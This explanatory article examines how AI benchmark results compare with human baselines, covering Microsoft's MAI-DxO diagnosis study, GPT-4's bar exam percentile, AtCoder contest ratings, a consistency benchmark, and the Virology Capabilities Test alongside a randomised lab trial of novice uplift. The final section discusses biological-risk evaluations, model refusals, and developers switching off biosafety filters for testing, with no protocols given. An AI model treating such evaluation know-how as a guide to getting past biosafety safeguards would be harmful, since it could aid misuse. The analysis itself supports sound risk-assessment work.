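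The version in *Science* added doctors who had reference materials. Microsoft AI presented this version in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The October 2026 figures in the next table come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and the ratios and gaps are calculated from the scores.

| Comparison | AI | Doctors | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
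|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: puzzle cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 65.6 |
| 2026: puzzle cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026: puzzle cases, textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |
| 2026: emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 |

### Why the ratio fell

The ratio fell from 4.3 to 3.8 between the two studies because both scores changed slightly. The AI's score was 2.5 percentage points lower, or about eight cases in 304, which chance could explain. The doctors' score was about two points higher, which mattered more because two points change the ratio noticeably when a score is as low as 20%. If the doctors had stayed at 19.9%, the ratio would have been 4.2.

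The ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 because textbooks and online references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, to 36%. The AI and the cases stayed the same. If some of the doctors found the published cases online, 36% overstates their ability, but this can't have happened often, since they still got almost two thirds of the cases wrong.

The last step, from 2.3 to 1.7, reflects a change of cases. The AI did slightly worse on the emergency cases than on the puzzles, and the doctors did 11 points better. EconoTimes does not specify whether the doctors could use references on these cases. If they could not, the fair comparison is 3.8 with 1.7, and changing the cases made a much bigger difference than changing the resources.

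The accuracy ratio can mislead. On the emergency cases, the doctors were right 47% of the time and the AI 80%, so the AI was 1.7 times as accurate. That is close to the maximum, since even a perfect system would be only 2.1 times as accurate as the doctors. The same scores also mean that the doctors made 2.7 times as many errors as the AI, so a writer can choose the ratio that makes the gap look larger or smaller. The two scores and the conditions behind them are more informative than either ratio.

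News reports on the October study quoted different rows of the table. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reported that the AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who used textbooks and the internet. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, also used "more than twice". A third report from the same day, *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), used a figure close to the one in 2025 headlines, such as Mikhail's (2025) *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*. "Up to" four times is roughly right for doctors without references, but few readers would guess that the difference is much smaller when doctors can look things up.

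The AI may have scored well partly because it had memorized published answers. In 2025 MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest puzzles as on the older ones, and most of the 56 had appeared after the models' training data ended. That is good evidence that the system was not simply recalling answers. This check is weaker for newer models, because their training data may extend past the publication of all 304 cases. The 80% score on the emergency cases is some reassurance, because those cases did not come from a famous series of published puzzles.

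### A test set in which everyone is ill

Medical students learn to suspect a common disease before a rare one, because the common one is usually more likely. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether MAI-DxO was good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. Some patients have a common illness, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but many have rare diseases, and every case has a known diagnosis.

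None of the 304 patients was healthy or had only a minor complaint, so, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, they could not measure false positives. Even enriched screening sets include healthy women. On the puzzle cases, a system that suspected a serious disease in every patient would never be wrong to do so, though it could still name the wrong disease or run up a large bill.

Doctors are used to a different mix of cases. Most people who see a family doctor about tiredness or a cough don't have a rare disease, and testing all of them for one would do a lot of harm. Trying the ordinary explanation first is therefore a good habit in a clinic, but it would lose doctors points on these puzzles. This may explain part of their low score, although nobody has tested how much.

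The emergency cases are closer to daily work, since according to 凤凰网 they represent common reasons for visiting US emergency departments. But a single accuracy figure of 80% combines all kinds of mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the AI missed something dangerous or how often it diagnosed a disease that wasn't there.

### Reweighting the results

A reader can estimate the scores for a different mix of cases by multiplying the score for each type by that type's share of patients and adding the results. If half of a hospital's patients were puzzle cases and half resembled the emergency cases, the AI would be right for 81.5% of them and doctors with references for 41.5%, a ratio of 2.0. With one puzzle case for every 19 emergency cases, the AI would be right for 80% and the doctors for 46%, a ratio of 1.7.

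The AI did better on both types of case, so the doctors could come out ahead only if the patients included a type missing from the test. Suppose that of 1,000 people who come to a clinic, ten are puzzle cases, 190 resemble the emergency cases, and 800 have nothing serious. The right answer for those 800 is that they need no further investigation. Suppose also that doctors give this answer for 95% of them and the AI for 70%. These two percentages are invented, but the scores for the other patients are the reported ones.

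| Patients | Number | AI right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle cases | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Emergency cases | 190 | 152 | 89 |
| Nothing serious | 800 | 560 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 853 |

The doctors are now ahead by 85% to 72%, even though the AI is much better at diagnosing people who are ill. This result depends heavily on the invented figures. If the AI recognised about 87% of the people with nothing serious, it would draw level with the doctors. At 90%, it would lead by 88% to 85%. At 95%, the doctors' own rate for this group, it would be right for 92% of all patients, only 1.1 times the doctors' overall score.

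A system developed on cases where there is always something to find might keep looking for it in healthy people. But MAI-DxO also has a role meant to block wasteful tests, and language models have learned that most headaches are harmless, so it might not. Neither published score measures how well the AI recognises people with nothing serious, so the scores can't show which is right.

Even in the version of the example where the doctors win, some patients would be better off with the AI. It correctly diagnoses 67 more of the ill patients than the doctors, but it also wrongly finds something in 200 more of the patients who are not ill. That is about three extra false alarms for each extra correct diagnosis. As in breast screening, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

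### Generalists, specialists and teams

Microsoft's comparison included only generalists, although in a hospital a specialist or a team usually takes over cases as hard as the journal's. Nori and colleagues gave the example of a patient with a complex undiagnosed cancer. A primary care physician would form some initial theories and refer the patient to a cancer specialist, who would order the advanced tests and reach the diagnosis.

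Doctors could not refer patients in the benchmark. A family doctor who correctly suspected a blood cancer and would have sent the patient to a haematologist that day still had to name the exact disease. Under the Judge's rules, an answer in the right general category with a major error about the specific disease earns 3 points, which counts as wrong. Many of the doctors' wrong answers may therefore have been useful first steps in cases they would never have handled alone. The share of answers that earned 3 points would show how often this happened.

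Adding specialists would probably have narrowed the gap, but it is hard to know by how much. A rheumatologist would have an advantage on the rheumatology cases and perhaps none on the rest. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* also compares an AI system with doctors on hospital patients, and its doctors included a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. Such doctors may do no better than a generalist outside their own fields. A fair test would give each case to a specialist in the right field, or let a generalist choose which specialist to ask and count a wrong referral as a delay.

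Specialists do not always beat AI in their own field either. *LungDiag* describes a system for diagnosing respiratory diseases, which its developers compared with nine certified respiratory physicians on 110 patient records. For the first diagnosis, the best physician had an F1 score of 0.541 and the system had 0.745. Access to the system raised the physicians' score to 0.834. The result does not transfer directly to Microsoft's puzzles, because the records did not focus on rare diseases and the doctors could not question or examine the patients. Still, it is a reason not to assume that specialists would have matched Microsoft's system.

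*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has a more suitable design for rare diseases. In the study, 42 orthopaedic physicians, 15 of them senior, diagnosed 40 rare diseases related to their specialty, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI model. They could not look anything up between the two rounds. Here the restriction has a clear purpose, since otherwise an improvement in the second round might have come from a textbook.

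### Microsoft's defence

King and Nori argue that no single physician could master the full range of the journal's cases, while AI can combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. This is a fair description of the results. In a remote clinic with one family doctor and no specialist nearby, a generalist working alone is the right comparison, and a system that solves 83% of very hard cases could be extremely valuable. In a large teaching hospital, the right comparison is a team of doctors. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or whole teams, but the 2026 study still used individuals.

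The company's second argument is about cost. Harsha Nori, quoted by The Express Tribune, said that the researchers also measure "how judiciously and carefully" the system works through a case. In 2026 a version designed to save money still got 81% of the puzzles right. EconoTimes puts its estimated cost at less than half that of other systems, whereas 凤凰网 puts it at a half to a third of the doctors' cost. Both figures use list prices for simulated tests, some with made-up results, and leave out the travel, the waiting and the risks of an invasive test. Since the same prices apply to everyone, they are more useful for comparing doctors with AI than for predicting what a hospital would save.

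Microsoft can also point out that the doctors and the AI started from the same few sentences about the patient and put their questions to the same Gatekeeper. The AI could order several tests at once, while the doctors made one request at a time. But when the researchers imposed the doctors' rule on MAI-DxO, its accuracy on the 56 newest cases stayed at 83.9%. Making both ask for information is a strength of the design. As Dominic King of Microsoft told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," yet earlier tests mostly gave the AI a complete one.

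Even with equal access, the test conditions were less natural for doctors than for language models, which work in text. Doctors normally see and examine their patients, so the 47% they scored on emergency cases is a poor estimate of how often they reach the right diagnosis at work.

### The planned hospital study

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that treated the o1 study's emergency patients. Patients will describe their problems to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with independent assessments by physicians. The Express Tribune reports that the first task will be triage in emergency department waiting rooms. EconoTimes describes the study as planned and gives no start date, but the Korean article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it has begun.

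If the researchers ran the comparison on patients from a waiting room, they would include many people who turn out to have nothing serious. The benchmark lacks such patients, and including them would let the researchers count false alarms. The doctors could also see and examine their patients, which should give a more realistic human score. If the researchers included everyone who arrives, rather than only those the hospital admits, they could replace the invented 70% and 95% in the example above with measured figures.

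The comparison would still not show whether patients do better when doctors use the system. That would take a randomised trial, like the Swedish one on mammography. Other researchers may fill some of the remaining gaps sooner because, according to 박, Microsoft will release the benchmark's scoring code and its method for estimating costs. That would make it easier to run the same cases with specialists or with teams.

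## Bar exam percentiles, contest ratings and one-try scores

The medical studies tested at least some doctors, though not always under fair conditions. AI developers often instead give a model an exam or contest that people have already taken, then look up where its score would have placed it among them. They report the result as a rank or a percentile, which is the share of people who scored lower. Readers can understand either one without knowing anything about the exam, but both depend on who else took it and how the organisers added up the results.

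### GPT-4 and the top 10%

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the US, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many states share. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from writing. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* put the total at 297 and noted that it beat even Arizona's high pass mark of 273; the most common is 270.

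In *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not cite a source for the one it reported. The researchers who ran the test had mentioned in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

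Most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score in a July chart, then estimated its percentile among first-time takers and among those who passed.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
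| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group. That is the figure for a score of 300, while 45th is the figure for 298.)

The last two rows are less certain than the July row because Martínez had no published scores for first-time candidates. He assumed these scores followed a bell curve and estimated its width from the pass rate in New York.

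### One score in three populations

The same score can have a different percentile when the group of candidates changes. In a hypothetical group of 100 first-time candidates whose scores are spread as Martínez estimated, 31 score below 270 and fail, 31 pass with less than 298, and 38 score 298 or more. A score of 298 is therefore higher than 62% of the group's scores. If 150 repeat candidates join the group and 140 of them score below 298, the same score is higher than about 81% of the scores.

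| Group | People | Scored below 298 | Percentile of a 298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time candidates | 100 | 62 | 62nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 69 | 31 | 45th |
| First-time and repeat candidates together | 250 | 202 | 81st |

Illinois's February chart gives an even higher percentile than the last row. Repeat candidates probably don't fully explain this. Even if they made up 60% of the group and all scored below 300, a score of 300 would only reach about the 86th percentile with first-time candidates like those in the example. February's first-time candidates were probably also weaker than July's.

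The right comparison group depends on the question. In remarks reported in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time candidates seemed the most accurate comparison. If the percentile is supposed to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, he suggested using those who passed. He acknowledges a weakness of that second comparison in the paper. A lawyer gains almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so candidates have little reason to aim higher, and their order above it is a poor guide to who is the better lawyer. The 45th percentile therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 was a slightly below-average lawyer. Finding out whether it could pass the exam doesn't require a percentile.

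Percentiles also magnify small differences in the middle of the range, where many people have similar scores. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, almost exactly the original result. Its score rose from 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question to 79.5% with carefully written instructions and several worked examples. That gain of about nine percentage points moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates. The higher score was six points above the one OpenAI had reported, so the published score understated what GPT-4 could do on this half of the exam.

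### How lawyers graded the essays

GPT-4 did worst on the written half, and its score there is the least certain. Official graders are trained, have a detailed guide to each question, and grade 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. GPT-4's graders were lawyers from the research team, who at first knew whose answers they were reading. Instead of an official guide, they used examples of "good" answers published by Maryland, which does not disclose the marks those answers received. Independent lawyers then graded samples without knowing the source and gave marks at least as high. This makes favouritism less likely but does not show that the marks match what a bar examiner would have given.

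Martínez calculated that if GPT-4's true writing score were nine points lower, its writing would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. GPT-4 would have had to lose more than 28 points to fail in most states, so the claim that it passed is much more secure than any claim about its percentile.

Official grading is also far from exact. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams that language models conduct by chat, cites a study of clinical exams for UK physicians in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about 1 in 25 pass-or-fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 graders in computing education used the same rubric and showed almost no agreement.

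Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 was a big advance. He estimated that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, 60 percentile points below GPT-4. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so neither OpenAI's percentile nor Martínez's describes the models lawyers can use today.

### How a contest rating is built

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 40 past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Each contest sets a problem with no known perfect solution, such as finding a short route for a series of pickups and deliveries. About 1,000 people enter each contest, and they keep improving their programs for about four hours in short contests and one to two weeks in long ones. AtCoder converts each person's place into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500, then combines those scores across contests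 into a rating.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best among the models that could revise their programs. It had four hours per problem to write, test and improve them. Its average performance of 1520 put it in the top 22.3% of active contestants, but its rating of 2104 put it in the top 11.8%.

The two placings differ because the rating rewards high scores and hardly penalises low ones. AtCoder designed it this way so that people would take risks and enter contests even when they expected to do badly. To see the effect, suppose a simplified rating gives half the weight to the best of a contestant's five results, a quarter to the second best, an eighth to the third and a sixteenth to each of the other two.

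| | Five results | Average | Rating | Results of 1600 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady contestant | 2100, 2000, 1900, 1800, 1700 | 1900 | 2006 | 5 |
| Erratic contestant | 2400, 2000, 1300, 1200, 1100 | 1600 | 2006 | 2 |

These two people have the same rating, but an employer who needed dependable work would not consider them equal. When Imajuku and colleagues compared o4-mini-high with people rated between 2050 and 2150, it resembled the erratic contestant.

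| Share of problems with a performance of | o4-mini-high | People with a similar rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 or more | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The first row is weak evidence that the model had more brilliant results than these people, because 5.0% of 40 problems is two problems and 4.0% would be 1.6. In the second row, the model reached 1600 on 13 of the 40 problems, while people with its rating would reach it on 22 or 23, a gap too large to be due to chance. People rated 1600 to 1700 did about as well as the model on this measure, reaching 1600 on 33.9% of problems.

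A rating that depends mostly on a model's best results can also place it too low. Imajuku and colleagues recalculated o4-mini-high's results using only ten of the 40 contests, which happened to include none of its six best results. Its rating fell to 1386, in the top 48.2%, while its average still put it in the top 31.2%. They recommend reporting a model's average and the spread of its results instead of its rating.

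Neither measure corrects for differences in working conditions. The model had four hours for the long contests, while people had a week or more, and it did worse in those than in the short ones (1307 against 1677). But it could write more than 100 programs in one session, which no person could do.

The placings are from 2025 and are now outdated. The same paper already included a better result, from a search procedure that had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 1,000 programs per problem. On the ten-contest subset, its average was in the top 6.8%, and it cost about $100 per problem. Google also reported gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a leading university programming contest. That result shows great skill at problems with definite solutions, but it doesn't directly measure how a model would do in a two-week optimisation contest.

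### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models are right every time. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

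On one try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a stricter measure that gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

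The researchers collected six answers to each question. The usual way to estimate a four-attempt result from six answers is to take every possible set of four and find the fraction that are entirely correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five of the 15 possible sets exclude it, so the question counts as one third reliable even though five of its six answers were right.

A score falls further under the stricter measure when the errors are scattered than when they are concentrated. Two models could both be right 97% of the time on one try. If the first makes random slips, so that every answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right is 0.97 to the 16th power, or 61%. If the second is always right on 97% of the families and always wrong on the rest, it passes 97% of them.

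The real models are between these extremes. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had been random slips, it would have passed only 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes most random slips, but it doesn't correct errors on a picture that the model misreads every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

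Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with these one-try scores could still fail most multi-step tasks, as small errors add up. If errors are random and can't be corrected, a model that gets 97% of steps right would fail more than half of all tasks with 23 or more steps. If errors are concentrated in certain steps, the outcome depends more on the task. A model might finish a long job because it always gets those steps right, yet fail every time at a short one that includes a step it always gets wrong.

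The benchmark is also an enriched test set, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A model that fails 3% of these questions would probably fail a smaller share of the everyday questions people ask it. The filter may also affect the ranking, because a new model may share weak spots with its predecessors, and two of the five earlier models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

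Rewording a question can change a model's result in either direction. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on alternative versions of benchmark questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model solved 93.8% in the original wording, 77.8% in every wording and 97.8% in at least one. It solved 64% of the problems it had failed in the original wording in at least one other wording. One-try scores thus tend to be higher than the share of problems a model solves reliably and lower than the share it is able to solve.

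### Whether people face the same demand

People rarely have to meet the standard of *Humanity's First Exam*. A bar candidate can pass in one attempt with 270 points out of 400, and can retake the exam after failing. Candidates who pass don't have to return the next day and answer four versions of every question.

People also did worse than the best models in the only available comparison. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of questions favoured the people, because an original question was included only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly and some earlier model got it wrong. If the raters' errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. That figure is almost certainly too low, because people's errors are concentrated too, but it shows that comparing the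 models' 86% with an assumed human score of 100% would be misleading.

Running the same test on people would be difficult. The model starts afresh each time, but a person who sees a question four times will remember the first answer and repeat it, so researchers would have to leave weeks between attempts. People are often inconsistent when they make the same judgement twice. The computing graders described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, for example, did not agree with their own earlier marks.

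There are still good reasons to demand more consistency from a model than from a person. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if they all misread the same kind of image, a second copy is a poor check on the first. Two clerks are less likely to make exactly the same mistake. Offices have also had a long time to learn where people make mistakes and add checks there, but much less time to do the same for models, which make some errors where nobody would think to check a person's work.

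### What a pass says about a person and about a model

An exam score is good evidence that a model can answer new questions of the same kind under the same conditions. It is also useful for comparing two models if both get the same questions and instructions. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was large whichever group of test-takers Martínez compared them with.

A bar exam score is weaker evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job than that a person can. Martínez points out that the exam covers general law, not the law of any one state, and that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for a living. He considers the essays closer to legal work, and GPT-4 did worst on them. Both objections also apply to human candidates, but the exam is still reasonably informative about them because people who pass tend to have other skills the job requires. Someone who has learned enough law to pass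 has usually spent years studying it, and can also remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing and ask a colleague for help. The examiners don't need to test these abilities because nearly everyone who passes has them.

A model may pass an exam without the other skills we would expect of a person who passed, since its skills do not go together in the same way. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 was near the 90th percentile on the bar exam but between the 8th and 22nd on an English literature exam for high school students. The contrast is greater now. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow, while current models sometimes fail to name the colours of letters in a neon sign. A person who could make that progress could also name the colours,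 and people who judge a model by one impressive result tend to assume the same of it.

Martínez also argues that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had learned from so much text. This matters less for legal work, where lawyers can look things up, than for interpreting the score. Remembering the rules suggests that a person has studied and practised using them, but it may show only that a model had the rules in its training data.

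An exam can also understate the value of a model with uneven abilities. No bar exam tests whether a candidate can read 10,000 documents overnight, because no human could.

Testing models on work tasks avoids some of these problems. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. The strongest current models came out later. A low score needs as much scrutiny as a high one, because what it means depends on how graders treat partly correct work and how well people in those jobs would do under the same rules.

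## A virology test and a laboratory trial

AI companies also test what their models know about dangerous subjects. A score above the experts' is a warning, and companies use such scores to help decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on a prominent virology test. That summer, researchers gave some novices in a laboratory access to o3 and similar models, and others access to only the internet. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the main tasks.

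### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a problem in a laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. It also left out material it considered too hazardous.

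For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions in their stated specialties. They matched the task more closely than the experts in the o1 study, where internal medicine specialists stood in for emergency doctors. The research group Epoch AI notes that the virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%.

o3 scored 43.8%, but on the whole test, so the two averages cover different questions. The 94% is the better comparison, because SecureBio obtained it by scoring o3 on the same questions each virologist had answered.

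### Why the experts scored only 22%

The virologists' score of 22% is so low partly because of the scoring rule. SecureBio explains in its report on a later model, GPT-5.5, that a question in its multiple-response tests can have several correct answers, and the test-taker must select all of them. Someone who gets most of a question right scores the same as someone who gets it all wrong, so the 22% doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about their own work four times out of five.

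If every question had five statements and a reader had to judge all five correctly to get the point, the chance of getting it would be the reader's accuracy on a single statement raised to the fifth power, assuming the reader's errors were independent.

| Statements judged correctly | Questions scored as correct |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 88% | 53% |

In this example, the virologists' 22% corresponds to judging about three quarters of the statements correctly, and o3's 44% to judging 85% correctly. The rule lowers both scores and turns a gap of 11 percentage points into a ratio of two to one. It does not change who scores higher, as long as everyone's errors are scattered in the same way, so the claim that o3 beat most of the experts is more secure than the claim that it was twice as good.

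The choice of questions lowers scores too. SecureBio wanted problems on which people get stuck without experienced help, so it removed the easy ones. A large lead on hard questions can shrink in ordinary work. Suppose 70% of the problems in a laboratory were routine ones that virologists and o3 both solved 90% of the time, and the rest were like the test. The virologists would then solve about 70% of all problems and o3 about 76%.

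A third reason is that each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of the experts' and models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

Virologists who get stuck usually ask colleagues, which the baseline did not allow. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant to measure how well groups of experts do on the test. A group would probably be much better than an individual at finding a consensus answer, so o3's lead over a team could be far smaller than its lead over virologists working alone.

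### From test scores to safeguards

Epoch AI lists the VCT among the three public benchmarks that appear most often in AI companies' assessments of biological risk. The companies report many of these assessments in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards it has. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one system card included SecureBio's virology tests and several tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

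The clearest link between these evaluations and a decision is the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers a virology test with images, trials of how much the model helped people, questioning by outside experts and several other evaluations. Based on the combined results, Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which it later described as precautionary. Because scores were rising, Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. This claim is much weaker than saying that the model was as good as a virologist, and a test score can support it much more easily.

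In June 2025, OpenAI executives similarly expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk category of the company's safety framework, Fortune (2025) reported.

Scores have continued to rise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| | Score on the VCT | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
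| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (limited release June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |

A third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, *RSP Evaluations*, reports a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But scores from different reports may not be strictly comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses only the text questions, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also lists 279 questions in the full test instead of 322.

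Refusals complicate the scores further. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens. If refusals count as wrong, the model appears to know little; if they are excluded, it scores higher than GPT-5.5, but on less than a tenth of the questions. To find out what a model could do without its safeguards, a developer has to switch them off, as OpenAI did with its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests.

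The percentile can't rise above 100%, so it no longer separates the strongest models. Companies have also started asking harder questions. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

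### What happened in the laboratory

None of these scores measures what a person can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves on five tasks using harmless materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

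The researchers chose the AI models partly for their high scores on the VCT. The models included o3 and ran with their safety filters off. The trial is therefore an unusually direct check on what a model's VCT score means for novices who use it.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus. The counts below for individual tasks are calculated from the published ratios and differences.

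| Outcome | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
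| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

AI access made no significant difference to the main outcome or to any single task, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and reached the cell culture goal about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues left out people who had missed too many sessions, the AI group's lead in cell culture became significant (80% against 63%). That result is less reliable, because attendance can depend on how well the work is going, and they tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

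The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

### Does the test overstate the danger?

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, concluded from the 2025 test results that AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The trial is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Of the 77 novices who had a model that outscored nearly all the virologists, 73 still failed to complete the core tasks.

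Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model's test score may not predict how much it helps novices in the laboratory. Virologists wrote the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do significantly better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check this.

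Results were very different for work on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and that they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. But the AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost even in tasks that required no lab equipment.

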